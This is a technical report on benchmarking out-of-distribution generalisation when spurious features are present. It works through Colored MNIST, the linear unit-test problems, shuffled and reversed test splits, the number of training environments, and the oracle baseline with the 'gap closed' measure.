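# Evaluating out-of-distribution generalisation under spurious correlations

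## Why an ordinary test set misses reliance on spurious features

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a trained model's ability to predict well on data that differ systematically from its training data. Machine learning developers usually split labelled examples at random into a training set and a test set, then report accuracy on the test set. This measures only how well the model predicts on data from the same distribution. Any regularity in the training data, including an accidental one, also appears in the test data. A model that relies on an accidental regularity therefore scores well even if that regularity would fail elsewhere.

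The usual illustration comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a network trained on them can reach a low error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. It will then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports similar behaviour in a commercial image tagger, which returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for cows in an Alpine pasture. For one picture of cows by the sea, its top five labels included no animal, and for another the closest was "mammal".

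*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped predict the diagnosis because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. A random split of the original scans could not have exposed this, because the training and test sets would have had the same tokens and pneumonia rates.

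In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. All three score well on new images of the same kind, so a larger test set of that kind would not distinguish them. When the experimenters moved the stars and moons around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on position. Models still rely on spurious features in newer tasks. In *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for classifying sounds from a handful of examples, accuracy falls step by step as the background noise becomes a more misleading cue.

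### Environments, features and groups

An *environment* is a data source or condition with its own distribution of inputs and labels, such as a hospital, a camera location, or a country where someone photographed cows. Many authors call this a "domain". An *invariant feature* has the same relation to the label in every environment considered, so among inputs with a given value of the feature, the frequency of each label is the same in every environment. A *spurious feature*, or shortcut, is one whose relation to the label changes between environments.

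Both definitions depend on which environments are considered. If cows stood on grass 90% of the time in every environment, grass would count as invariant, even though it isn't part of what makes an animal a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of the cow pictures show pasture and another where 90% do. That difference is evidence that grass is not invariant, and it is lost when the pictures are pooled and shuffled. They point out that the makers of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, did the same thing. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, but MNIST's training and test sets contain similar mixes of writers.

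*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, pools the data from all training environments and minimises the average error, ignoring which environment each example came from. Data are *in-distribution* (ID) if they come from the training environments and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if they come from an environment with a different distribution. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) observes that we cannot expect to predict well in an unseen environment without assuming that it has something in common with the training environments.

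A *group* is one combination of label and spurious feature. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard example, Waterbirds, a dataset with four groups made by placing photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. Most birds appear on the matching background, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. On data with the same mix, a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy. A model trained with ERM scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

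*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) defines a group on Waterbirds as this report does, but uses "environment" to mean the background. In this report, a background is a value of the spurious feature, and an environment is a distribution in which the groups occur in certain proportions.

### Colored MNIST in numbers

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, a small dataset for which one can calculate every relevant score by hand. They constructed it in four steps.

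1. Give each digit image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. This is the label noise.
3. Draw a colour code that equals the final label, except that it flips with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments, 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

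Colour, the spurious feature, therefore agrees with the label in 90% of examples in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Shape, the invariant feature, agrees with the label in 75% of examples in all three environments because the noise in step 2 is the same in each.

The table compares two idealised models, one that predicts from colour alone and one that ignores colour and identifies the shape perfectly. For the ordinary test set column, we assume equal numbers of new examples from the two training environments.

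| Model | 90% environment | 80% environment | Ordinary test set | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary test set puts the colour model ahead by ten points. In the test environment it is behind by 65.

Combining shape and colour in a better way would not help ERM either. Shape is right with odds of 3 to 1, and colour with odds of 4 to 1 in the 80% environment and 9 to 1 in the 90% environment, so when the two indicate different labels, colour is more likely to be right in both environments. The most accurate rule for the training environments is therefore to follow colour every time, and more training data would only bring ERM closer to that rule.

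Real networks come close to the calculated accuracies. Over ten runs, Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% for ERM in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. The training accuracy is a little above 85%, presumably because the network also fits some of the label noise in its training images. The test accuracy is above 10%, so the network must make some use of shape. An otherwise ordinary model that saw only greyscale images scored 73.5% in the training environments and 73.0% in the test environment. Anyone choosing between the two networks by training-environment accuracy would pick the ERM network, which is 14 points more accurate there but 56 points less accurate in the test environment.

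Accuracy on each of the four groups shows where the errors are. The colour-only model is right on every example whose colour matches its label and wrong on all the others, so its worst-group accuracy is zero in all three environments, while the shape-only model scores 75% on each group. Someone who already suspected colour and had recorded it could have found the problem in ID data by computing accuracy for each group, but not from average accuracy alone.

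The 25% label noise makes colour the more informative feature by design, but models can also rely on a shortcut when there is no label noise. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks where the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly and a simple linear rule on that feature is enough. They added a two-valued "colour" to noise-free MNIST digits and fitted the linear classifier with the widest margin between the classes. As they strengthened the training correlation between colour and label, accuracy with the correlation reversed got steadily worse. They attribute this to two kinds of skew that the correlation produces in the training data, one geometric and one statistical, and show that in easy tasks of this kind, linear models ignore the spurious feature when both skews are absent.

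When an invariant feature fully predicts the label, the wrong model no longer has to score higher on the ordinary test set, but it may score almost as well as a good one. Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM on Waterbirds with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Under strong regularisation, average accuracy was 95.7% for ERM and 96.6% for group DRO, while worst-group accuracy was 21.3% and 84.6%.

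### Invariant risk minimisation

Methods that try to avoid shortcuts usually exploit the differences between training environments. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), the proposal for which Arjovsky and colleagues devised Colored MNIST, looks for a representation of the input on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment. Colour fails that requirement: the right confidence to attach to "red means 1" is 90% in one environment and 80% in the other, so no single classifier on colour is best in both. Shape passes, at 75% in each. Solving the problem exactly is hard, and the practical version, IRMv1, minimises a penalised sum over the training environments:

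Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Φ is the whole model, Rᵉ its average loss in environment e, and w a dummy multiplier on its output. If scaling the output up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the model is penalised. A colour model with a compromise confidence of 85% is penalised in both environments, since more confidence would reduce the loss in one and less confidence would reduce it in the other. The weight λ sets how much invariance matters relative to fit, and at λ = 0 the method is ERM. On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% at test, not far short of the greyscale model. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes variants of the same dataset on which IRMv1 fails, most clearly when colour is the invariant feature and the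 digit is not.

### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Not every drop in OOD accuracy comes from a shortcut. In their main experiment, Beery and colleagues found that a classifier of animals in camera-trap pictures had an error of 19% at the locations it was trained on and 41% at new ones. The mix of species was similar, so it probably did not cause the gap. But the new locations also had unfamiliar scenery, so we cannot tell from the higher error alone whether the model had learned to associate particular animals with particular backgrounds or just did worse on backgrounds it had not seen.

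Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, give the two cases names and a measure. Let p and q be the training and test distributions, and let z range over the features that do not determine the label. *Diversity shift* concerns values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions, a set S. *Correlation shift* concerns values that occur in both, a set T, but go with the labels differently:

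D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root keeps features that are rare in either distribution from counting for much.

When Colored MNIST has only the 90% environment for training, red and green are about equally common in training and test, so S is empty and D_div is 0. Among red digits, the share with label 1 falls from 90% in training to 10% at test, and the share with label 0 rises by the same 80 points. The changes are reversed for green digits. D_cor is therefore half of 1.6, or 0.8. Real data come without a list of their features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which distribution a labelled example came from and compute the two quantities on the features it learns. For this pair of distributions, they estimated a diversity shift of 0.00 and a correlation shift of 0.67.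 The second estimate is too low, but together they identify the type of shift correctly. When Ye and colleagues instead kept the link between colour and label and turned the test digits blue, the estimates were 0.93 for diversity shift and 0.00 for correlation shift.

By this measure, the camera-trap data fall under diversity shift, as do PACS and OfficeHome, whose environments are visual styles such as photographs and drawings. Colored MNIST, a version of the CelebA face dataset and NICO, which shows animals and vehicles in varying contexts, fall under correlation shift. The distinction matters when comparing methods, because Ye and colleagues tested fifteen alternatives to ERM and found that none beat it consistently on both kinds of dataset. The two that outperformed ERM under correlation shift, VREx and group DRO, did worse than ERM under diversity shift. Results also varied within correlation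 shift. IRM scored 60.2% on Colored MNIST against ERM's 29.9% when hyperparameters were chosen on test data, but it did slightly worse than ERM on CelebA.

Diversity shift is also easier to produce from existing data than correlation shift, because one can hold back a region of the inputs. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) do this for tables of numbers in *Rethinking GA²Ms*. They leave correlation shift to future work because, they say, separating spurious from genuine relations would take intensive hyperparameter tuning.

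### The protocol in order

The protocol below is for correlation shift. In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) ran most of it on a small scale, using six linear problems. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz developed much of the part on hyperparameters and repetition for image datasets.

1. Build training environments in which the strength of the spurious correlation varies, and a test environment in which the correlation vanishes or reverses.
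2. Train an oracle baseline, which is ERM on data with randomised spurious features, to estimate the best score attainable without the shortcut.
3. Check that a model using the spurious feature really does worse in the test environment than the best model that ignores it.
4. Choose each method's hyperparameters by a stated rule that uses no data from the test environment.
5. Repeat the whole pipeline with fresh data samples, splits, hyperparameter draws and initial weights, and estimate the variance from the repetitions.
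6. Score each method in every environment against both ERM and the oracle baseline before combining anything into an average.

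## Building environments in which the spurious correlation changes

Anyone building a benchmark for shortcuts has to decide what differs between the environments, how strongly the spurious feature predicts the label in each, how many environments to supply, and how the test split breaks the correlation. In a collection of photographs, these properties mostly depend on who took the pictures and where. In the six linear problems that Aubin and colleagues call unit tests, each decision is a line or a number in a short list of equations, so researchers can change it and observe the effect.

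### Three linear problems

Each input has five invariant numbers (x_inv) and five spurious ones (x_spu). The default is three environments with 10,000 examples each. In the equations below, N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, applied separately to each coordinate.

The regression problem has both causes and effects of the target among its inputs:

x_inv ~ N(0, σₑ²)

ỹ ~ N(W_yx · x_inv, σₑ²)

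x_spu ~ N(W_xy · ỹ, 1)

y = the mean of the five components of ỹ

Only σₑ² differs between environments. The random matrices W_yx and W_xy are the same in all of them. To see why the effects are spurious, take a version with one cause and one effect, and set both matrices to 1. The best prediction from the two inputs together is then

ŷ = (x_inv + σₑ² · x_spu) / (1 + σₑ²)

The right weight on the effect is 0.09 when σₑ² is 0.1, 0.60 when it is 1.5 and 0.67 when it is 2. The best prediction from the cause alone is ŷ = x_inv in every environment.

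Several families of methods cannot handle this problem. Domain-adversarial methods look for features with the same distribution in every environment, but the spread of x_inv changes with σₑ². Some of them match distributions within each class instead, which is hard when the target is continuous. Invariant causal prediction, which searches for a suitable subset of the inputs, needs prediction errors with the same distribution in every environment, but the spread of these errors changes too.

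In the cow and camel problem, a fraction s of the animals are cows, and a fraction p of each species stands on its usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels.

x_inv = 0.01 · (±1 + noise), with + for cows and − for camels

x_spu = ±1 + noise, with + for grass and − for sand

y = 1 if the components of x_inv add up to more than 0, otherwise y = 0

Here the invariant features determine the label exactly, while the background predicts the wrong label for 1% to 5% of the animals. But the invariant features are a hundred times smaller than the background features, so a model needs very large weights to use them. Gradient descent is slow to reach such weights, and most forms of regularisation penalise them. Invariance penalties may not help either. As the number of dimensions grows, the background features alone are more likely to fit every training example, and a penalty computed from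 the training error then cannot discourage the model from using them.

In the small-margin problem, the label comes first and all ten features depend on it:

y = 0 or 1, with equal probability

x_inv ~ N(±0.1, 0.01), with + for y = 0 and − for y = 1

x_spu ~ N(±μₑ, 0.01), with the same signs

Each environment has its own μₑ, a list of five numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The spurious features therefore separate the classes by a wide margin, but in a different direction in each environment. The invariant features separate them by a small margin in the same direction everywhere, and even the best classifier on them makes some errors. Learning a boundary that is the same in every environment therefore means a higher training error.

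Anyone rebuilding this problem should check the noise level, because the sources differ. Aubin and colleagues' notation makes the variance 0.1, but *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.1 as the standard deviation, which is the value used above. A variance of 0.1 would raise the error of even the best classifier on the invariant features from 1.3% to 24%.

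| Problem | What varies | Three default environments | Additional environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | σₑ² | 0.1, 1.5, 2 | uniform between 0.01 and 10 |
| Cows and camels | p | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | uniform between 0.9 and 1 |
| Cows and camels | s | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | uniform between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Small margin | μₑ | a new random vector each | a new random vector each |

The background's relation to the label differs between environments, even though the changes in p look slight, because s changes as well. Together, these changes make the share of cows among animals on grass 89%, 97% and 99.6%.

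Each problem also has a scrambled version, in which a random rotation, the same for all environments, mixes the ten numbers before the model receives them. In the plain versions, every coordinate is either invariant or spurious, so a method can succeed by dropping the spurious ones. That would be of little use on photographs, where no single pixel represents the cow or the grass. In the scrambled versions, a method must find the right combinations of inputs.

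A method's error can differ greatly between the plain and scrambled versions of a problem. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, tested ANDMask, which updates a weight only if the gradients from most environments would move it in the same direction. On the small-margin problem with five environments, they measured an error of 0.01 on the plain version and 0.50, which is chance, on the scrambled one. Results for their own method, inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA), conflict. On the cow and camel problem, Aubin and colleagues found that more environments helped IGA only in the plain version, while Koyama and Yamaguchi, using the same published code, report zero error on both versions with five environments.

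### Shuffled and reversed test splits

Aubin and colleagues generate their test data from the same equations as the training data, then shuffle the spurious features across examples, so a cow may receive a camel's background. Grass and sand remain as common as before in each environment but no longer carry information about the animal. In Colored MNIST, the correlation instead reverses at test time, so predicting the label from colour is wrong 90% of the time.

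The table shows what several idealised models would score on Colored MNIST under each kind of split. One of them classifies a random fifth of the images by colour and the rest by shape.

| Model | Ordinary test set | Shuffled colours | Reversed colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour on a fifth of images | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Colour only | 85% | 50% | 10% |
| Opposite of colour | 15% | 50% | 90% |
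| Same answer every time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A reversed split is more sensitive to weak reliance on colour than a shuffled one. The model that follows colour on a fifth of the images scores 13 points below the shape model when the colours are reversed, but only 5 points below when they are shuffled. Reversal also distinguishes a model that follows colour from one that has learned nothing, which shuffling cannot do.

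The disadvantage of reversal is that ignoring colour is no longer the best strategy. A model that predicts the opposite of what colour suggests beats the shape model by 15 points, so a developer who tunes on the reversed data may end up with a model that relies on the reversed correlation. With shuffled colours, relying on colour in either direction lowers accuracy, so only a model that ignores colour can reach the best score. A shuffled split is therefore better for a headline number. Where the builder controls the spurious feature, a reversed split takes almost no effort to add, and it helps to interpret a low score.

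Koyama and Yamaguchi's theory gives another reason to include an environment in which the spurious feature is uninformative. They show that a predictor based on invariant features has the best worst-case performance across the possible environments if each environment has a modified counterpart in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond what the invariant features provide. Their example pairs a dog outdoors with the same dog in front of a studio's green screen, in the same wind and light. If every possible environment showed animals in their natural habitat, the background would always help, and ignoring it would be a mistake. If the possible environments included complete darkness, even the animal's appearance would no longer be invariant.

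Chance on a shuffled split is not always 50%. In the cow and camel problem, p and s imply that a model using only the background would have errors of 43%, 50% and 42% in the three environments after shuffling, and Aubin and colleagues measured the same errors for IRMv1. In the first environment, 70% of the animals are camels, so a model that always answered "camel" would have an error of 30%. Scores on a shuffled split should therefore be reported with the majority-class score.

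### How many environments a method needs

In the small-margin problem, if a weighted sum of the five spurious features has weights w such that w · μₑ = 1 in every training environment, it has exactly the same relation to the label in all of them, because the noise is equally large everywhere. The sum then passes any test of invariance on the training data, although it will fail elsewhere. With three training environments, w has to satisfy three equations in five unknowns, which have many solutions. With six, it has to satisfy six equations, which in general have no solution.

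According to Wang and colleagues, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2021. In a linear model of this kind with d_s spurious dimensions, IRM needs at least d_s + 1 training environments to learn the invariant solution, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. With non-linear predictors, IRM fails to learn this solution.

Wang and colleagues propose invariant-feature subspace recovery, which reaches the same number by direct calculation. The method averages the inputs of one class in each environment. These averages differ only along spurious directions, so the method identifies those directions, removes them and trains an ordinary classifier on what is left. Since E averages can reveal at most E − 1 directions, it needs one more environment than there are spurious dimensions. On both versions of the small-margin problem, it matched the oracle baseline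 once there were more than five environments, while IRMv1 and the other methods needed more.

Aubin and colleagues kept the number of spurious dimensions at five and varied the number of environments from 2 to 10. On the unscrambled small-margin problem, IRMv1 and ANDMask came close to the best attainable error at about six environments. Scrambling did not hurt IRMv1, but ANDMask's performance collapsed. When they instead kept three environments and added spurious dimensions, every method got worse on this problem.

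The counting rule does not hold for all three problems. On the regression problem, IRMv1 and ANDMask approached the oracle's performance in the first experiment, and adding spurious dimensions did not worsen their results in the second. On cows and camels, plain ERM outperformed both as the number of environments varied.

Koyama and Yamaguchi's errors on the small-margin problem show how much the number of environments matters:

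| Method | Plain, 5 environments | Plain, 10 | Scrambled, 5 | Scrambled, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| IRM | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| ANDMask | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| IGA | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Oracle baseline | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With ten environments, ERM does nearly as well as the methods meant to improve on it, presumably because the ten random spurious directions largely cancel in the pooled data. With five, more than one combination of features is invariant, and a method that looks only for invariance can't determine which is the right one. Testing at only one of these values would reveal little about the difference between ERM and IRM, so it is better to plot performance against the number of environments.

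The number of environments required also depends on what information a method uses. A second version of subspace recovery compares variances instead of averages, and it needs only two environments if the variances of the spurious features differ between them. These variances don't differ in the original small-margin problem, so Wang and colleagues made a variant in which the spurious standard deviation varies between 0.1 and 0.3. The second version matched the oracle on this variant with two or more environments.

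Having more classes also reduces the number of environments needed. In *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) prove that with k classes and d_s spurious dimensions, their method needs only ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 environments. For five spurious dimensions and three classes, that is three environments, and their experiments roughly agree. A failure with few environments therefore counts against a method only if the data contain information that the method should have used.

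### When one more environment changes the outcome

The choice of environments matters more than their number. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, added a single training environment to Colored MNIST. Colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in one variant of this new environment and 20% of the time in the other. The test environment had the usual 10% agreement.

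| Colour agreement in training | Pooled agreement | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 85% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 26.0% |
| 90%, 80%, 70% | 80% | 16.3% | 43.8% | 36.4% |
| 90%, 80%, 20% | 63% | 52.6% | 51.7% | 71.4% |

These are test-environment accuracies over three trials, with hyperparameters chosen on test-environment data, so they overstate every method's performance, but the pattern is still clear. ERM still performed poorly when the third environment had a weaker correlation in the same direction, whereas a third environment with the opposite correlation doubled ERM's accuracy, matching IRM.

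The pooled agreement between colour and label explains most of this. Shape is right 75% of the time. Adding an environment where colour is right 70% of the time leaves colour the better predictor in the pooled data, so minimising average error still favours it. With a 20% environment instead, colour is right only 63% of the time overall, and minimising average error favours shape. The only remaining reason for ERM to learn the shortcut is that colour is easier to learn, and the benchmark no longer tests whether a method can find an invariant feature that ERM would pass over. Builders of similar datasets should publish the pooled accuracy of both the spurious and the invariant feature.

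*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rotated-Colored MNIST to test the effect of adding training environments. The dataset keeps the binary labels and 25% label noise of Colored MNIST and arranges the environments in a grid, with rotations in steps of 45° and colour-flip probabilities in steps of 0.1. In the test environment, digits are upright and the flip probability is 0.5, so colour doesn't predict the label. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues trained on 3 to 17 environments and held the total number of training examples fixed, so that adding environments didn't add data.

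One of the methods they tested was CORAL, which aligns the statistics of a network's features across environments. With its weakest penalty, CORAL scored 51% with three or five environments, 68% with seven and 72% with nine, then fell to 69% with seventeen. With a penalty 500 times as strong, it peaked at 68% and fell to 60%. Nguyen and colleagues' own method, which aligns features only within subsets of the environments, peaked at 75% and fell to 73%. They conclude that each additional environment adds a constraint, and that too many constraints remove useful information along with the shortcut. CORAL's steeper fall under the strong penalty supports this.

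However, the mix of correlations and rotations also changes as environments are added. Nguyen and colleagues describe drawing the environments at random from the grid. If they were taken in grid order instead, colour would agree with the label in 90% of the pooled examples with three environments, 80% with five and 67% with seven. Colour's agreement would then drop below shape's 75% at the point where accuracy jumps. Rotated digits would enter only after the ninth environment, where accuracy starts to fall, and would replace upright ones in the fixed budget. The sweep has no ERM curve, which would have shown how much of the rise and fall occurs without any alignment. The low scores are also ambiguous, because eight of the twelve results with three or five environments are exactly 50.79%, which could come from following colour or from giving the same answer every time.

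### Matching the problem to a method's assumptions

Koyama and Yamaguchi left out the regression problem when they tested IGA. Their theory assumes that the whole distribution of y given the invariant features is the same in every environment. In the regression problem, only the average of y given those features is the same, because the noise around it grows with σₑ². Aubin and colleagues require only the average to stay fixed, so the problem is fair by their standard.

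The objection is correct, and it also applies to other methods. VREx, for instance, penalises differences in loss between environments, but here even a perfect predictor has a larger loss where the noise is larger. A poor score on this problem would show that VREx's assumption fails, but we would learn little about how well the method works when the assumption holds.

But real environments often differ in noise, so leaving the problem out means a common situation goes untested. A hospital with older equipment, for example, may produce less predictable labels without any change in what the symptoms mean. A method's designers also should not be the only ones to decide which problems it is tested on. It seems better to run every problem, state in advance which ones satisfy the method's assumptions, and report the others as tests of how the method behaves when those assumptions don't hold.

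Koyama and Yamaguchi also built a dataset that violates the assumptions of other methods. Their Extended Colored MNIST adds a blue channel that is on more often in some environments than in others. When it is off, 25% of the labels are flipped, and when it is on, 75% are, so the best predictor needs both the digit and the blue channel. A method that keeps only features with a fixed distribution would discard blue and could reach at most 25% accuracy in the worst environment, compared with 75% for a model that uses both. In that environment, IGA reached 59%, IRM 43% and ERM 18%.

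### Synthetic, semi-synthetic and natural data

Synthetic problems have a known right answer, and researchers can rerun them with any parameter changed. They are most useful for showing that a method fails. If a method can't separate five invariant numbers from five spurious ones even when its assumptions hold, there is little reason to expect it to work on images. Success is much weaker evidence, because a linear problem leaves out the difficulty of learning features.

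Semi-synthetic datasets combine real inputs with a spurious feature that the builder controls. Besides the MNIST variants, Wang and colleagues used a version of Rotated Colored Fashion MNIST. The task is to predict how far a picture of clothing has been rotated, and redder pictures are rotated further. In the original dataset, this correlation is reversed at test time. Wang and colleagues removed it from the test set instead, so that relying on colour in either direction lowers test performance. They also grouped the pictures into environments by redness, so each environment covers a range of redness values. IRM needs discrete environments, so its results depend on choices like this grouping.

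Builders can also select natural examples without altering them. Salaudeen and Koyejo did this with PACS, whose pictures come in several styles. In one environment, the urban class (dogs, guitars, houses and people) contained cartoons and the other class (elephants, giraffes and horses) contained paintings. A second environment swapped the styles, and a third contained ordinary photographs. Each environment served as the test set in turn. ERM scored 31% and 43% on the two environments with swapped styles and 98% on the photographs. With only two classes, unfamiliar pictures alone would not normally push accuracy so far below 50%, so the low scores are good evidence that the model relied on style.

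A builder who uses fully natural data controls very little. The training set of iWildCam, which contains camera-trap pictures of 182 species, covers 243 camera locations that differ in scenery, lighting, viewpoint and the frequency of each species. Nguyen and colleagues trained an existing mixture-of-experts model for comparison. Its macro F1, which weights all species equally, was 47 on new pictures from cameras in the training set and 27 on pictures from other cameras. The gap alone is not enough to identify its cause, and whether natural benchmarks contain a harmful spurious correlation at all has to be checked separately.

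Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tried to get closer to natural conditions while keeping control. They used five datasets with several labelled attributes per image and chose training examples to produce a spurious correlation, a shortage of some attribute values, an absence of others, or any combination of these. In one example, every square in the training data is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, and the background is orange or green but never purple. In the test data, all combinations are equally common, which makes colour uninformative, as shuffling does. Each dataset has 33 such configurations. Adding three natural datasets gives 168 pairs of training and test data, on which they compared 26 algorithms.

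Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the rest, the others added little difficulty. Methods that helped against one kind of shift tended to help against the others, and simple data augmentation did best overall.

The example with the red squares also shows the drawback of a perfect correlation. If every square is red, the training data contain no evidence about whether the label refers to shape or colour, and a model that uses shape does so because of its architecture, its pretraining or the augmentations. The cow and camel problem leaves between 1% and 5% of the animals on the wrong background, and a method can learn from those few examples. A perfect correlation is suitable for finding out which feature a model is biased towards, but testing whether a method can learn the invariant feature from data requires training environments that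 contain counterexamples at different frequencies.

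## The oracle baseline: training on randomised spurious features

A test error is hard to interpret without knowing how low it could have been. On the regression problem from the unit tests, IRMv1 has a mean squared error of 0.20 in the first environment and 21.27 in the third. Most of the error in the third environment comes from noise that no model could predict from the invariant features, so the higher figure does not by itself show that the method fails there. The oracle baseline estimates this unavoidable error. It is an ordinary ERM model trained on data in which the experimenter has randomised the spurious features, so it has no shortcut to learn.

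### How to train the oracle

Aubin and colleagues randomise the spurious features in every split, not only in the test data. The procedure has four steps.

1. Within each environment, shuffle the spurious features across examples in the training, validation and test splits. All the spurious values of one example should move together, so that shuffling breaks only their link with the label and the invariant features.
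2. Train ERM on the shuffled training data, with the same kind of model, the same number of updates and the same number of hyperparameter trials as every other method.
3. Choose the trial with the lowest error on the shuffled validation data.
4. Report its error on the shuffled test data alongside the errors of ordinary ERM and the other methods.

Ordinary ERM uses the same shuffled test split, but its training and validation data keep the correlation. The difference between the two errors is therefore the extra error from learning on correlated data. The oracle's validation data must also be shuffled so that they resemble its test data. If they kept the correlation, the search could favour a model that had learned a trace of the shortcut by chance.

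The hyperparameter search affects how large the gap between each method and the oracle appears. Aubin and colleagues gave every method, including the oracle, 20 random hyperparameter trials. *Enhancing Unit-Tests for Invariance Discovery* (De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo, 2022) later showed that established algorithms could solve one of the six problems with better tuning alone, so at least on that problem, some of the original gap was due to the search.

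When the data come from known equations, one can calculate the oracle's expected error and use it to check the code. In the regression problem, the published equations make the target the mean of five noisy numbers, each with noise variance σₑ², which is 0.1, 1.5 and 2 in the three environments. The best prediction from the causes alone should then have an error of σₑ²/5, or 0.02, 0.3 and 0.4. The oracle's reported errors are 0.05, 11.27 and 19.93. The code probably treats 0.1, 1.5 and 2 as standard deviations and sums the five numbers, which would give errors of 0.05, 11.25 and 20. Anyone who rebuilds the problem from the equations alone will get much smaller errors, which are not comparable with the published ones.

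### Gap closed

*Gap closed* measures how much of the distance between ERM and the oracle a method removes:

gap closed = (ERM error − method error) / (ERM error − oracle error)

The gap closed is 0% for a method that matches ERM, 100% for one that matches the oracle, and negative for one that does worse than ERM. For IRMv1 in the first regression environment, it is (1.62 − 0.20) / (1.62 − 0.05), or 90%. The table gives the errors that Aubin and colleagues report for all three environments, with the gap closed in brackets.

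| Method | First environment | Second environment | Third environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.62 | 14.25 | 24.22 |
| IRMv1 | 0.20 (90%) | 11.98 (76%) | 21.27 (69%) |
| ANDMask | 0.11 (96%) | 11.39 (96%) | 20.28 (92%) |
| IGA | 4.47 (−182%) | 18.46 (−141%) | 29.48 (−123%) |
| Oracle baseline | 0.05 | 11.27 | 19.93 |

IRMv1 works in the third environment, though less well than in the first. In the third, its error is 7% above the oracle's, but ERM's is only 22% above, so IRMv1 had little room to improve on it. In the first, IRMv1's error is four times the oracle's, while ERM's is 32 times the oracle's.

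This measure also makes small changes in the raw errors easier to see. On the scrambled version of the problem, ANDMask's error in the second environment rises only from 11.39 to 12.13, but the gap closed falls from 96% to 70%.

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja et al., 2021) reports errors averaged over environments, which show how misleading raw errors can be. When the number of training environments in the regression problem rose from three to six, IRM's average error more than doubled, from 11.15 to 23.04, but so did the oracle's, from 10.42 to 22.21. Ahuja and colleagues explain that the additional environments have noisier labels. The gap closed by IRM rose from 75% to 93%. The six-environment figures are very uncertain, with standard deviations larger than the means, but they don't show that more environments made IRM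 worse.

The formula works equally well with accuracies. On the original Colored MNIST, ERM scored 17.1%, IRM 66.9% and the greyscale model 73.0%, so IRM closed 89% of the gap, although its accuracy would look mediocre for a two-class problem without this comparison.

Because ERM's error appears in both the numerator and the denominator, a badly tuned ERM makes every method look better. If a longer search had reduced ERM's error in the first regression environment from 1.62 to 0.80, IRMv1 would have closed 80% of the gap instead of 90%, with no change in IRMv1 itself. The percentage should therefore always be reported with the three errors.

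### The pure-shortcut reference

It also helps to know how badly a model would do if it used nothing but the spurious feature. For the cow and camel problem, we can calculate this from s, the share of cows, and p, the share of animals on their usual background. The share of animals on grass is

g = ps + (1 − p)(1 − s)

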